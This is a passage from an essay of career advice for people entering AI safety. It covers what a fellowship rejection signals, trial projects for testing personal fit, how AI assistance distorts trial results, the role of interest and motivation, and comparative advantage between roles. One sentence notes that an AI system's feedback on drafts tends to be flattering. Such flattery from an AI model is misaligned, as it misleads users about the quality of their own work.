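References also depend on whom a candidate has met. An able engineer in Nairobi with no contacts in the field would look weak by this standard. Lacking a reference makes it harder to get hired, but it isn't evidence of poor fit. A candidate with a former mentor can ask them for a blunt comparison with others they have supervised, including on research taste, speed and independence.

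A better test would be to compare applicants' admission scores with what they later achieved. The MATS report has no such figures, and any fellowship that made the comparison would face range restriction. Suppose admission scores correlate at 0.4 with later success among all applicants, and the programme takes the top 3%. Among the people admitted, the correlation would be only about 0.15. A programme would need about 350 fellows to detect a correlation that small reliably, and a study of 50 could easily conclude that the scores were worthless. The programme would do better to follow up some of the people it rejected as well.

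### What one rejection shows

The same assumptions show how much an applicant can learn from being turned down. A correlation of 0.4 is about what a structured interview achieves. If ability and admission scores both follow bell curves, an applicant's score is

score = 0.4 × ability + 0.917 × luck,

where all three are in standard deviations from the average applicant, and 0.917 is √(1 − 0.4²). To be in the top 3%, the score must be above 1.88. Someone whose ability is 2 standard deviations above average needs luck of at least

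(1.88 − 0.4 × 2) / 0.917 = 1.18,

which happens about 12% of the time. Averaging this chance over everyone in the truly best 3% gives 14.7%, or roughly one in seven.

In a pool of 10,000 applicants, 300 belong to the best 3% and the programme admits 300, but only 44 people are in both groups. The other 256 of the best are among the 9,700 rejected. A randomly chosen applicant therefore has a 3% chance of being in the best 3% before the decision and a 2.6% chance after a rejection. The result isn't very sensitive to how good the selection is:

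| Correlation between score and ability | Share of the best 3% admitted | Chance that a rejected applicant is in the best 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 2.6% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 2.3% |

An acceptance is much more informative than a rejection. With a correlation of 0.4, the average admitted applicant is 0.91 standard deviations above the pool's average, at about the 82nd percentile. The average rejected applicant is only 0.03 standard deviations below it, because almost everyone gets rejected.

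The chance that an applicant would be a top performer was small before they applied, and a rejection makes it slightly smaller. Someone who had good reason to think they were a strong candidate can stay nearly as confident after a rejection, but the rejection doesn't give anyone else a reason to think so.

Applicants rejected in the final round should usually raise their estimate of their own fit, because the stage they reached can matter more than the rejection. Someone who reaches the top 10% but misses the top 3% should expect to be 0.61 standard deviations above the average applicant, at about the 73rd percentile. Someone cut in a first round that removes the bottom half should expect to be at about the 37th percentile.

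### Repeated rejections and feedback

Evidence from repeated rejections accumulates slowly. Suppose five programmes each admit 3% of applicants and make independent errors. All five would reject about 46% of the truly best 3%. Someone with five rejections would have a 1.6% chance of being in the best 3%, down from 3% before applying, and should expect to be at about the 45th percentile of applicants.

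Errors in hiring decisions about the same person aren't independent, because a person sends similar applications everywhere and uses the same referees. If a weak writing sample caused the first rejection, it probably caused the next four as well, so those four add little evidence about ability. Changing the application before trying again makes the next result more informative. Applying for different kinds of role also helps, because the results can be compared. If someone has five early rejections from research programmes but has reached the last round for two policy jobs, the results suggest that they would do better in policy.

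An applicant can learn more from a few sentences of specific feedback than from all five decisions. If a reviewer says the experiments were careful but the question was uninteresting, the applicant learns that their research taste needs work and that an engineering post might suit them now. If the applicant was rejected because no mentor had room for another fellow, the rejection gives no information about them.

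## Testing fit with short projects

Trying a small piece of the work usually gives someone faster, more detailed evidence of fit than applying for a job, which often means a long wait for only a yes or no. 80,000 Hours recommends a ladder of tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort and moving to a more demanding one only if the answer is still unclear.

Before starting, the person ranks the roles they are considering, however roughly, and lists the facts that would most change the ranking. 80,000 Hours finds that the most important questions are often practical, such as whether the person would get the job or whether it would pay enough to cover their student loans.

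### The ladder

Reading takes two to five hours and mainly shows what people in the role do all day. 80,000 Hours often sees people rule out whole areas, such as government, without being able to explain what anyone there does. A person can stop reading once they can describe an ordinary week in the job or have found a firm obstacle, such as a citizenship rule. Many people read for far too long. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025), a guide to studying the inner workings of AI models, says academic types commonly read papers for months before writing any code, and recommends spending at most a month on all the basics.

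Talking to practitioners takes 2 to 20 hours. 80,000 Hours suggests talking to one practitioner, then a friend who can give an outside view, then three more practitioners. The most useful questions are which traits make people succeed in the job and how the person asking compares on each, because this resembles a structured interview. Much of this time is other people's, so it makes sense to stop when the answers start to repeat.

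These conversations can also lead to better tests. In *How to make career decisions and have impact*, a coach, Lynette, describes looking into journalism in 2023. The people she spoke to explained how much of the job is interviewing and advised her to test her fit by pitching articles to editors.

A short project of one to four weeks is usually the first step that shows how well someone does the work, though the first test can be much smaller. Many people who apply to work with Nanda on the MATS fellowship spend a weekend on a small project in a field that is new to them. Nanda expects this to reveal much more than reading would about whether they want to do the research. After that, Nanda recommends two to four weeks of projects that last one to five days each, then sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, the researcher should drop the project unless it looks truly promising.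 The researcher also needs a separate rule for when to give up on research altogether.

An internship or a period of study shows how someone works once the novelty has gone and colleagues depend on them, but it takes two to 24 months. 80,000 Hours often meets people who want to try economics and apply straight for a master's degree, when they could read a textbook first. A trial post of a couple of months can be ideal because the employer also wants to know quickly whether the person fits. Anyone making a longer commitment should first set a date for deciding whether to continue.

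80,000 Hours advises people to stop testing when their best guess stops changing or they run out of the time they budgeted. They may still feel very uncertain at that point, but more research probably won't help much.

The quickest test isn't always the best one to do first. Lynette quotes Jacob Steinhardt's rule of ordering the parts of a research project by how much he learns per hour. Suppose a policy job makes sense only if the person is eligible for it and can write a decent memo. They are 90% likely to be eligible, which takes half an hour to check, and 40% likely to write a decent memo, which takes four hours to test. Checking eligibility first saves an average of 24 minutes (a 10% chance of skipping four hours), while writing the memo first saves 18 (a 60% chance of skipping half an hour). If the memo took only two hours, writing it first would save more time.

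### What a test is worth

Suppose someone is choosing between research and a fallback job in engineering. Research would be worth 10 if they suited it and 1 if they didn't, and they think there is a 20% chance that they do. The fallback is worth 3 either way. Without a test, research is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8,

so they should take the fallback.

Now suppose they can do a trial project that 70% of good fits and 20% of other people would pass. Their chance of being a good fit and passing is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and their chance of being a poor fit and passing is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. They therefore pass 30% of the time, and research is then worth

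(0.14 × 10 + 0.16 × 1) / 0.30 = 5.2.

If they fail, research is worth only about 1.8 and they take the fallback. The whole choice is now worth

0.30 × 5.2 + 0.70 × 3 = 3.66,

which is 0.66 more than the fallback alone. The gain shrinks quickly as the test gets noisier:

| Good fits who pass | Others who pass | Chance of good fit after a pass | Value of the choice | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
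| 100% | 0% | 100% | 4.40 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 20% | 47% | 3.66 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 3.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 40% | 24% | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| 45% | 45% | 20% | 3.00 | 0 |

These figures ignore the time the test takes. If the payoffs are for a ten-year career and the test produces nothing useful, accounting for the time spent on a one-month project with the 70% and 20% pass rates lowers its value only from 3.66 to 3.63. A two-year degree that was no more accurate would have a value of 2.93, which is worse than taking the fallback without any test.

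A test has value only if some result would change the decision. With these payoffs and pass rates, someone who thinks they have less than about an 8% chance of suiting research should take the fallback even after a pass, and someone who thinks they have more than about a 43% chance should choose research even after a failure. A second, equally accurate project would add only about 0.04, because research is still slightly better after one pass and one failure. This is a good reason to follow 80,000 Hours' rule about stopping.

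The example also assumes that the choice is permanent. If a poor fit would become obvious after one year out of the ten, and the person could then move to the fallback at no cost, taking a research job immediately would be worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3) = 4.24.

Someone who already has a job offer and could easily leave the job should probably take it and treat it as the test, rather than doing a trial project first. Most newcomers, however, don't have an offer.

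### Testing a type of work

Students often do a research project to find out whether they suit a cause, such as preventing pandemics. freedomandutility (2023) argues in *Test fit for roles / job types / work types, not cause areas* that they mostly learn whether they suit the project's style of research. Someone who hated laboratory work on pathogens would probably hate laboratory work on meat substitutes too, but might enjoy studying pathogens at a computer. Claire Zabel, who had watched many careers in effective altruism over ten years, strongly agreed.

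BenSchifman, a commenter who knows legal work well, agreed only partly, because someone might enjoy drafting an international agreement to ban certain AI models but dislike suing on behalf of animals, though both are legal work. This seems right, but it is mainly a reason to define the type of work more narrowly, by how similar the daily tasks are. In AI safety, a person who does badly at proving theorems about future systems has learned little about whether they could run experiments on present ones, and almost nothing about whether they could manage a fellowship.

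The test should include the dull parts of the job. Denis, another commenter, pointed out that a three-hour laboratory experiment might first require a week of ordering materials, analysing risks and booking space.

### A good test for each role

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how Hume designed a hiring test for Anthropic's performance engineers, who make the company's models run faster. He wanted the test to resemble the real job, give candidates many chances to show their ability instead of relying on one insight, and avoid requiring narrow background knowledge. These aims are also useful for people testing their own fit, though even professionally designed work samples predict performance only modestly.

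Lynette's first practical test was meant to show whether she could write fast enough to be a journalist. She spent a week trying to draft a blog post every day. She couldn't, but blogging differs enough from journalism that she learned little about her fit. She later thought it would have been better to take the headline of a short published article, draft her own version in a day and compare the two.

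For empirical research, a good test is to replicate a recent paper and then extend it. Replication tests whether someone can get experiments to work, and the extension tests whether they can choose a question and make sense of a surprising result. According to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind once said it would probably interview a candidate for a research engineering job who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. AI coding tools have since made replication easier, so the extension is now the more important part. Anyone who plans to spend over 100 hours on the project should first ask a researcher whether the paper is a good choice.

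Theoretical research needs a different test. 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one problem and about as long trying to come up with new ideas about it.

An aspiring engineer can make a change to a shared codebase and work on it until the maintainers accept it. This tests whether the person can read unfamiliar code, respond to criticism and finish the boring parts. A hiring manager at Anthropic told 80,000 Hours they would want to interview anyone who could write a complex new feature or fix a very serious bug in a major machine-learning library within a few weeks. AI tools have changed what that measures, and it is a high bar. A small fix that the maintainers have already asked for is a better first attempt.

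To test their fit for policy work, someone can write a two-page memo for a real reader, such as a legislator's assistant who has to take a position on a bill next week. The reader can say whether the memo helped and which questions it left unanswered. Writing a memo doesn't test whether someone can tolerate slow negotiations or work with people they disagree with, so it also helps to sit through a committee hearing and take notes on what each side wants.

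Running a one-day workshop or a six-week reading group is a good test of fit for operations and field-building. The organiser has to book a room, keep to a budget, chase late replies and deal with whatever goes wrong. Attendance is a weak measure of success because it depends heavily on publicity. Better measures are whether participants received what they needed on time and what they did differently a month later. These tests are especially useful because there are few trial posts for generalists.

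Someone considering grantmaking can assess ten old or invented applications, write a decision and the reasons for each, and compare them with an experienced grantmaker's. Agreement on the decisions alone is weak evidence of fit, because someone who guessed at random would agree on at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time, and the experienced grantmaker may be wrong as well. The reasons show whether the person noticed an unrealistic budget or a plan that depended on one unavailable expert.

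The test should also include some time pressure, because grantmakers can't study every application closely. Lynette cites Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. In 2020, it spent 30 minutes on each of hundreds of ideas, two hours on each of dozens and 80 hours on the best five to ten. Someone could copy this by giving each application ten minutes and then studying three of them for a day.

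### What to record, and whom to ask

Before starting, the person should write down what they expect to happen, how many hours they will spend, and which results would move the role up or down their ranking. Otherwise they can easily count any result as a pass afterwards. If they can't think of a result that would change the ranking, they should choose another test. Lynette looks for tests whose outcome she can't confidently predict, because she expects to learn little from the others.

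During the project, the person should keep a simple log of hours, tasks and mood. Nanda recommends spending at least an hour after each small project reviewing what worked, what didn't and what to do differently.

The best person to ask for a verdict on a project is someone who has supervised others at the same stage. They may just be polite if asked "Is this good?", but will find it harder to dodge "Of the last ten beginners you worked with, how many would have done this better?"

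80,000 Hours advises people to average five or more expert predictions. Suppose each expert's forecast correlates at 0.3 with later performance and at 0.5 with every other expert's forecast. The average of three forecasts would then correlate at 0.37 with performance, compared with 0.39 for five and 0.42 for an unlimited number. Three careful readers would therefore be nearly as good as five, and they are easier to find in a field where senior people have little time.

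An AI system can help with an early draft. Its feedback tends to be flattering, so Nanda suggests telling it that somebody else wrote the draft and that the draft seems wrong.

### What can mislead

A trial can go much better with a strong mentor than without one. When Nanda started supervising, he was surprised by how much a weekly check-in helped. Newcomers to the field often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months under his supervision, though he says fellows' experiences vary wildly with the quality of the mentor. Someone who has done well this way should ask which of the important decisions they made themselves. Without a mentor, a capable person might spend a week on a fault that a colleague would have spotted in ten minutes. It therefore helps to do one small project with guidance and another without it.

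Almost everyone is bad at something new, and early practice can improve their results a lot. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. The 75 who never asked for AI help placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute at the start and 3.86 at the end of a session that typically lasted about an hour, so their first scores understated what they could soon do by nearly half.

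Most skills in AI safety take a long time to learn, so a bad first week is very weak evidence of poor fit. 80,000 Hours thinks that how fast someone improves, compared with people of similar experience, probably predicts long-term success better than how well they perform now. It also warns that enjoyment can come after expertise, which is a reason not to quit as soon as the work feels unpleasant.

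Whether a project succeeds depends partly on luck in the choice of topic. Suppose a person who suits research succeeds in 40% of small projects and a person who doesn't succeeds in 20%. Someone who started with a 20% chance of suiting research would have a 16% chance after one failed project, but only about a 6% chance after five failures. Several small projects on different topics are therefore a better test than one large one.

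Getting no reply from the people judging the work can also look like failure. Lynette sent a few pitches to news outlets and heard nothing. She reports that even established freelancers get replies to only about 20% of their pitches, so a freelancer who sent five would hear nothing about a third of the time.

Some abilities take longer to appear than a short trial lasts. Research taste develops slowly, and Nanda advises beginners not to worry about it at first, though he warns that they often become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones. A four-week project also can't show how someone copes with a year of failed experiments, and some employers doubt that even three months is long enough to judge a candidate.

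### When AI tools do part of the test

A trial's results are harder to interpret if an AI system did much of the work. Hume found that by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better on his test if they had given the whole task to Claude. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best score any person had achieved within the two-hour limit. Hume replaced the test with unusual puzzles that are less like the job.

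The same problem affects people who assess applicants. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to contribute to open-source software with a mentor's help. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied its mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, who said that proposals and early contributions now reveal less about an applicant's ability. One mentor accepted an applicant with a sound proposal who turned out not to know how to use Git, the standard tool for sharing code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an answer written by AI. The study didn't interview any newcomers, so these are only the mentors' impressions.

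People can fool themselves in the same way. Wu and colleagues predicted participants' speed without AI from their speed in the middle part of the session, when some could ask AI for help. The prediction was too high for those who had used AI, by 0.22 objects per minute, or about 6% of their actual speed. The error was small, but the AI only revealed one object's position at a time. An AI system that writes a whole program could lead to a much larger error.

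*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI raised people's scores on law-school admission questions by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a programming contest site, describes how two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output but differ in the skill they have acquired. Its results suggest that AI-free contests help distinguish between such programmers.

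Banning AI from the whole trial would also give misleading results, because people use it at work. Nanda thinks it's a mistake for anyone not to make it central to their coding. Someone who wants to check whether they understand the basics should do a small part of the project without AI. To test whether they could do the job, they should use the tools freely and then explain every important choice to a reviewer in a live conversation.

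Hume says his colleagues now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, and checking and simplifying Claude's code. He finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time. Someone running their own month-long trial has that time, so they can choose a project that depends on them.

### Who changes direction, and who can afford to find out

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people in AI safety change direction after a trial, or whether those who do are better off, so there are only individual stories. Kit Harris listed 50 possible roles, explored the ten most promising, did contract work for a charitable funder and then took a full-time job there. Lynette planned a service that would evaluate therapists and coaches in depth, and showed mock-ups to potential users before building it. The users cared more about insurance and specialisms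 than about her evaluations, and the best providers had little room for new clients, so she helped expand an existing directory instead.

These stories show that a small test can change a plan, but Lynette chose them as good examples from more than 25, so they can't show how often this happens. A fellowship could find out by asking applicants to rank roles when they apply and again a year later, then comparing the people it admitted with those it narrowly rejected.

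Trials are also much harder for some people than for others. A four-week project takes about 160 hours. Someone with savings can finish it in a month, but a parent with eight free hours a week would need 20 weeks and would do much of the work tired. If a reviewer compares their results without asking about this, the parent will look slower and less committed. There is little data on how many people these demands exclude. A commenter on *Every forum post on EA career choice and job search* worried that strong candidates apply for fewer jobs because they burn out on back-to-back tests and trials, which can go on for months. The commenter thought this might be harder still for people with caring duties, and asked whether employers could reuse each other's test results.

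People who can't afford unpaid work can apply for a grant to change careers, or join a programme that pays a stipend, such as Google Summer of Code. Nanda recommends Coefficient Giving's early-career grants. They can also test a skill in their present job, for example by volunteering to run a training day or review a colleague's code. The topic won't be AI safety, but this matters little if the daily tasks are similar.

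Trials also take up the time of the people who judge them. Xing and colleagues found that checking AI-assisted work used up time mentors would otherwise have spent teaching, and one organisation left Google Summer of Code because it could no longer handle the workload. Someone who wants their work judged should therefore send a short piece that they have already checked and can explain, with one or two specific questions.

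## Interest and motivation as part of fit

A trial project shows both how good someone is at the work and whether they enjoy it. Enjoyment matters for its own sake, but it affects fit only if it changes how much a person produces or how long they stay. Most of the evidence on these two effects comes from ordinary jobs and schools.

### Vocational interests

Interest tests usually score people on six kinds of work, which psychologists call Holland types: realistic, investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional. Someone who likes abstract problems would score high on investigative, and someone who likes selling on enterprising.

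*Vocational Interests and Performance* (2012) pooled 60 studies and found that interests predict performance and persistence at work and in education. The match between a person's interests and the job predicted performance better than the strength of an interest alone.

How strongly interests correlate with job performance depends on what the test measures. *Are you interested?* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2011) combined 74 studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between a single interest scale and job performance. The average was 0.10 for scales covering one Holland type and 0.23 for scales written for a particular job. *Interest congruence and performance* (2017) covered 92 studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between performance and how well a person's interests match the job, twice the correlation for interest scores alone.

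Holland types are too broad to help much with choosing between AI safety roles. Theoretical and experimental research are both investigative, and a person could love one and hate the other. It's more useful to ask whether someone would enjoy a particular task, such as spending a week finding out why a training run failed.

Interest seems to matter less for job satisfaction than people expect. Kevin Hoff and colleagues reviewed 105 studies with 39,602 participants and found only a weak link between how well a job matches people's interests and how satisfied they are with it, according to Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*. Hoff says the organisation, supervisor, colleagues and pay also matter, and that interest seems to matter more for performance than for satisfaction.

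*Misfit matters* (2021) suggests one reason the link with satisfaction looks so weak. Most earlier studies didn't distinguish between jobs that offer too little of something and jobs that offer too much. In two large samples, these mismatches often had different effects. For example, a researcher who loves mentoring but never gets to do it may not be as happy, or as unhappy, as one who is indifferent to mentoring but has to do a lot of it.

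### Intrinsic motivation

People are intrinsically motivated when they do something because they enjoy it or find it worthwhile in itself. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples covering 212,468 people and found a correlation of 0.26 between intrinsic motivation and performance. However, about 93% of these people were in schools and universities, and a single study supplied more than half of the total. The 42 workplace samples (13,583 people) had an average correlation of 0.34.

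The workplace figure may be too high, because workplace studies relied on self-ratings and other subjective measures more often than the other studies did, and people who like their job may rate their own performance generously. The correlation was 0.37 when people rated their own performance and 0.26 when they didn't.

Cerasoli and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation was more closely related to the quality of work (0.35) than to the quantity (0.26). When they considered financial incentives alongside it, incentives predicted quantity slightly better than intrinsic motivation did, but barely improved the prediction of quality. This suggests that enjoyment matters more in work where quality counts most, such as designing an experiment, than in work where quantity does, such as processing invoices.

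The paper also claims that people who enjoy a task rarely do it badly, which is much too strong. Even with a correlation of 0.34 between motivation and performance, someone at the 84th percentile for motivation has about a 36% chance of being below average at the job.

### What interest adds once ability is known

A weak predictor can still be useful if it contains information that the others lack. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, obtained raw data or new analyses from the researchers behind dozens of earlier studies. They found that ability and motivation correlated at only 0.07 and were equally important for predicting job performance.

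Their measures covered general drive and effort on a task, so they don't show that interest in a subject is equally independent of ability. If it is, we can combine the two by adding the squares of their correlations. With 0.31 for a cognitive test and 0.24 for interest match, the figure 80,000 Hours uses, the combined correlation is

√(0.31² + 0.24²) = 0.39.

If each standard deviation of performance again multiplies output by 2.7, the same figure suggests that someone whose interest match is one standard deviation above average can expect to produce about 60% more than an equally able person whose match is one standard deviation below. In a moderately complex ordinary job, the difference would be about 16%.

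A 60% difference could easily determine which of two similarly important roles to choose, but it can't make up for a tenfold difference in importance. Like the figures on self-ratings, the estimate comes from comparing different people, not the same person in different jobs.

It's less clear whether motivation matters more in some settings than others. In the 2018 analysis, ability accounted for 83% of the explained variance in training performance and motivation for 17%. This might mean a talented person can do well in a three-month fellowship without much drive, then struggle in a permanent job. But in the 2011 analysis, interest predicted training performance (0.26) better than job performance (0.14), so drive and interest may work differently.

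Psychologists also disagree about whether the effects of ability and motivation on performance mostly add, as the 2018 analysis found, or multiply. Critics objected that the statistical method was poor at detecting multiplication, and Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues defended their conclusion in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects* (2021).

Both sides could be partly right. Someone with no motivation would do no work, but few people like that have jobs and appear in studies. And if a supervisor's rating rises one point each time a worker's output doubles, two qualities whose effects add together in the ratings have effects that multiply in output.

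### How interest could improve performance, and the reverse

Cerasoli and colleagues say motivation could help by leading people to choose a task, put more effort into it and persist for longer. They cite a study of nurses that linked enjoyment of learning to effort. Over several years, someone who enjoys debugging will probably practise it more than someone who avoids it.

Persistence may be especially valuable in AI safety research because feedback is slow. Someone who cares only about the outcome may wait a long time for any encouragement, but enjoying the experiments provides some reward every week.

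Interest also leads people to explore things nobody asked them to study. A policy analyst who reads old treaties for pleasure may remember a useful precedent when a negotiation gets stuck. But exploration can waste time, as the researcher who warned against coding just for fun pointed out.

All these explanations assume that interest comes first, but Cerasoli and colleagues admit that performance may well increase motivation too. *Performance, incentives, and needs for autonomy, competence, and relatedness* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Nassrelgrgawi, 2016) found that performance correlated more strongly with satisfying the need to feel competent (0.37) than with satisfying the needs for autonomy (0.28) or connection with other people (0.25). People who do well presumably notice it and feel competent, which may make the work more enjoyable.

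If so, some of the correlation between interest and performance arises because success creates interest, and the 60% estimate is too high. This would also help explain why people sometimes enjoy work only after they become expert at it.

### Do people find their interests or develop them?

*Implicit Theories of Interest* (O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, 2018) reports five studies on what people believe about interests. People with a "fixed theory" think interests already exist and have to be found, while people with a "growth theory" think interests develop. In the first three studies, a fixed theory was more likely to dampen people's interest in subjects outside their existing interests, both when the researchers measured people's beliefs and when they influenced them. In the fourth study, people with a fixed theory were more likely to expect that finding a passion would give them limitless motivation.

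Association for Psychological Science's *Do You Discover Your Passion, or Cultivate It?* describes another experiment, in which people who had become interested in black holes read a dense article about them. Those with a fixed theory were more likely to lose interest, especially if they found the article hard.

These studies are about the effects of a belief, so they don't show that most people could learn to love any job. Rating a difficult article is also very different from spending a year on failed experiments, and the association notes that the long-term effects of changing these beliefs are still unknown. Five studies by one team are a modest basis for career advice, but they do suggest that someone curious about AI policy shouldn't give up just because the first technical standard they read is dull.

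### The dispute over following a passion

80,000 Hours advises people not to search for a calling. It argues that people mostly build their abilities through years of practice, so "What could I become good at?" is a better question than "What am I good at?" It also doubts that introspection can predict fit, because people make only a few big career decisions and wait years for the results, which gives them little feedback to train their intuition.

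Interest match correlates with performance only slightly less than cognitive tests do (0.24 versus 0.31), and it may add information that those tests miss. 80,000 Hours is therefore a little unfair in calling it one of the worst predictors of performance.

Bencsits replies in *The underestimated importance of passion in EA career advice* that interest and passion are the two dominant parts of fit. Even a brilliant person is unlikely to think a job suits them if it bores them, whereas an interested person can learn many of the skills they need. Bencsits also complains that 80,000 Hours treats fit as only one of four factors in impact, and interest as only one part of fit.

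The 2018 meta-analysis partly supports Bencsits, since motivation predicted job performance as well as ability did. But "dominant" is too strong, and motivation to work hard isn't the same as passion for a subject. Fit is one of four factors, but it can count for more than a quarter of the decision because it multiplies the other three.

Bencsits and 80,000 Hours disagree less than they appear to. Bencsits is writing for people who can choose freely, can earn a living from their passion and already want a career that does a lot of good. 80,000 Hours counts engaging work as part of a good job, and says people shouldn't become academics unless they would enjoy many hours of reading, writing and applying for grants. They mainly disagree about whether someone's present passion reliably predicts what they will enjoy and do well later.

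Another argument for enthusiasm is that becoming world-class takes an enormous amount of work. Thirty focused hours a week for 45 weeks a year comes to 6,750 hours over five years and 27,000 over twenty. A student can get a good grade by working extremely hard for a few months, but nobody can keep that up for decades. On this view, only people who love the work will put in enough hours to become world-class.

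80,000 Hours agrees that it is hard to keep doing work you don't enjoy for 10 or 20 years. But ambition, money and loyalty to colleagues also keep people working, and incentives predicted how much work people did at least as well as enjoyment did. Famous people who say they love their work may love it partly because they succeeded. The argument for enjoying your work is most relevant to someone who hopes to be among the best researchers in the field, and many other roles don't require world-class ability.

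### Fear, urgency, duty and status

People often go into AI safety because they fear what might happen, think little time is left, or feel obliged to help. None of these studies covered AI safety workers, so applying their findings to these motives takes some guesswork.

Fear can be a good reason to start working on AI safety, but it doesn't make spreadsheets or failed experiments more interesting. It may also draw anxious people towards work that keeps them anxious, such as imagining catastrophes in detail.

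Someone who expects AI to transform the world within three years has less time to develop a new interest, so their present interests should count for more when they choose a role. They may also feel that they have to work all the time, but a person who works 70 hours a week and quits after a year works fewer hours in total than one who works 40 hours a week for two years.

Duty isn't necessarily a weak motive. Cerasoli and colleagues note that the fuller version of self-determination theory, the main theory of intrinsic motivation, places several kinds of motivation on a scale from externally controlled to autonomous. A person who runs background checks because they believe the checks protect people can be acting autonomously even if they don't enjoy the task. Someone who does the same job only to avoid feeling guilty is closer to the controlled end, and seems more likely to resent it.

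Status is probably a poor guide to what people will enjoy. 80,000 Hours says that the best predictor of satisfaction is how engaging the work is from hour to hour, and that status matters much less. The organization often meets people who are attracted to a fantasy image of a job, such as a professor lecturing in a tweed jacket, and haven't thought about the hours of administration.

### Burnout and leaving

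The figures on leaving also come from other occupations. In the 2011 meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, interest correlated at −0.15 with leaving a job and −0.19 with intending to leave. The correlation with leaving is small, but it could matter over several years.

Suppose a fifth of the people in a job leave each year. A yes-or-no outcome with a 20% chance has a standard deviation of 0.4, so

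chance of leaving = 0.20 − 0.15 × 0.4 × interest,

where interest is in standard deviations from the average. Someone one standard deviation above average has a 14% chance of leaving in a year, and someone one standard deviation below has a 26% chance. If these chances stayed the same every year, 47% of the first group and 22% of the second would still be there after five years. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the least interested people tend to leave early. But for work that takes years to learn, interest may matter as much through persistence as through yearly output.

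Strong interest doesn't always protect people from burnout. 80,000 Hours describes an analysis of the Terman study, which followed more than 1,000 gifted men from 1921. Enterprising men who took high-pressure jobs that matched their personalities were more likely to burn out and die young. 80,000 Hours regards this as an unusual case, and the men worked in a very different job market. Still, a very driven person might be better off in a team that makes them stop work at a reasonable hour.

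People also often leave jobs for reasons other than poor fit. 80,000 Hours cites a headhunting firm that reviewed 20,000 placements and found that about 40% of senior hires had left within 18 months. Someone who wants to leave AI safety research can first ask whether they would stay if they had a different supervisor, a permanent contract or fewer hours. If so, changing employers may help more than changing the kind of work they do.

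### Caring about the goal and liking the work

Someone can care deeply about preventing an AI catastrophe and dislike everything a researcher does all day. Someone else can love the experiments and hardly care what they are for. Both may say they are passionate about AI safety, so more specific questions help:

| Question | What the answer can show |
|---|---|
| If another team solved the whole problem tomorrow, which of my tasks would I miss? | These are probably the tasks I like for themselves. |
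| Would I still want to do these tasks most days if they only helped a shop to manage its stock? | If not, it is mainly the goal that attracts me. |
| If running a fellowship's budget would reduce the risk more than my research, would I switch? | Reluctance suggests that I like research more than I care about the goal. |
| Would I take this job if I could never tell anyone about it? | Hesitation suggests that I want the status. |
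| Which tasks did I keep putting off during my trial? | These may be tasks I dislike, or ones I haven't learned to do yet. |

The last question is the most reliable because it is about what the person did. The others require people to imagine their reactions, which they may do badly. These are worth answering again after a few months of practice.

A person who cares about the goal but dislikes the work can look for a role with different daily tasks. Someone who likes the work but doesn't care much about the goal can still be very useful on a team where somebody else chooses the questions. If they work alone, they might follow an interesting puzzle that has nothing to do with safety.

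## Comparative advantage: dividing people among roles

Someone who ranks their own options by importance and fit is treating everyone else's choices as settled. But when two people are considering the same two jobs, the best choice for each depends on what the other does. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018) has an example with two invented people, Carlie and Dave, who could each do research or outreach. The numbers are units of good done:

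| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If each role has room for everyone, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. Neither needs to think about the other.

Now suppose there is only one post of each kind, and a second person in the same role would add nothing. The possible totals are

Carlie in outreach and Dave in research: 7 + 1 = 8

Carlie in research and Dave in outreach: 2 + 4 = 6

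So Dave should do research, even though he would do four times as much good in outreach if that post were free. Carlie is better than Dave at research too, but she would give up 5 units by moving to research, while he gives up only 3.

80,000 Hours calls the role in which a person would do the most good if nobody coordinated their "single-player advantage". Dave's single-player advantage is outreach. His personal fit relative to Carlie is also better in outreach, where he is 57% as productive as she is, than in research, where he is 50% as productive. He would therefore pick the wrong job if he multiplied importance by fit.

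### Ratios and differences

80,000 Hours says research is Dave's comparative advantage, meaning the role he would fill if both people were assigned to roles in the best way. In the original economic sense, his comparative advantage is outreach.

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo imagined that England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. If each country makes both goods, they need 390 men. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they need only 360. Portugal is better at making both, but its lead is bigger in wine. The Mises Institute quotes a footnote in which Ricardo applies the idea to two workers. One is 20% better at making hats and 33% better at making shoes, so he should make the shoes.

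Ricardo's rule compares ratios. Dave's output in outreach is 4 times his output in research, and Carlie's is 3.5 times hers, so Dave should lean towards outreach and Carlie towards research under this rule. This is the opposite of the best arrangement above.

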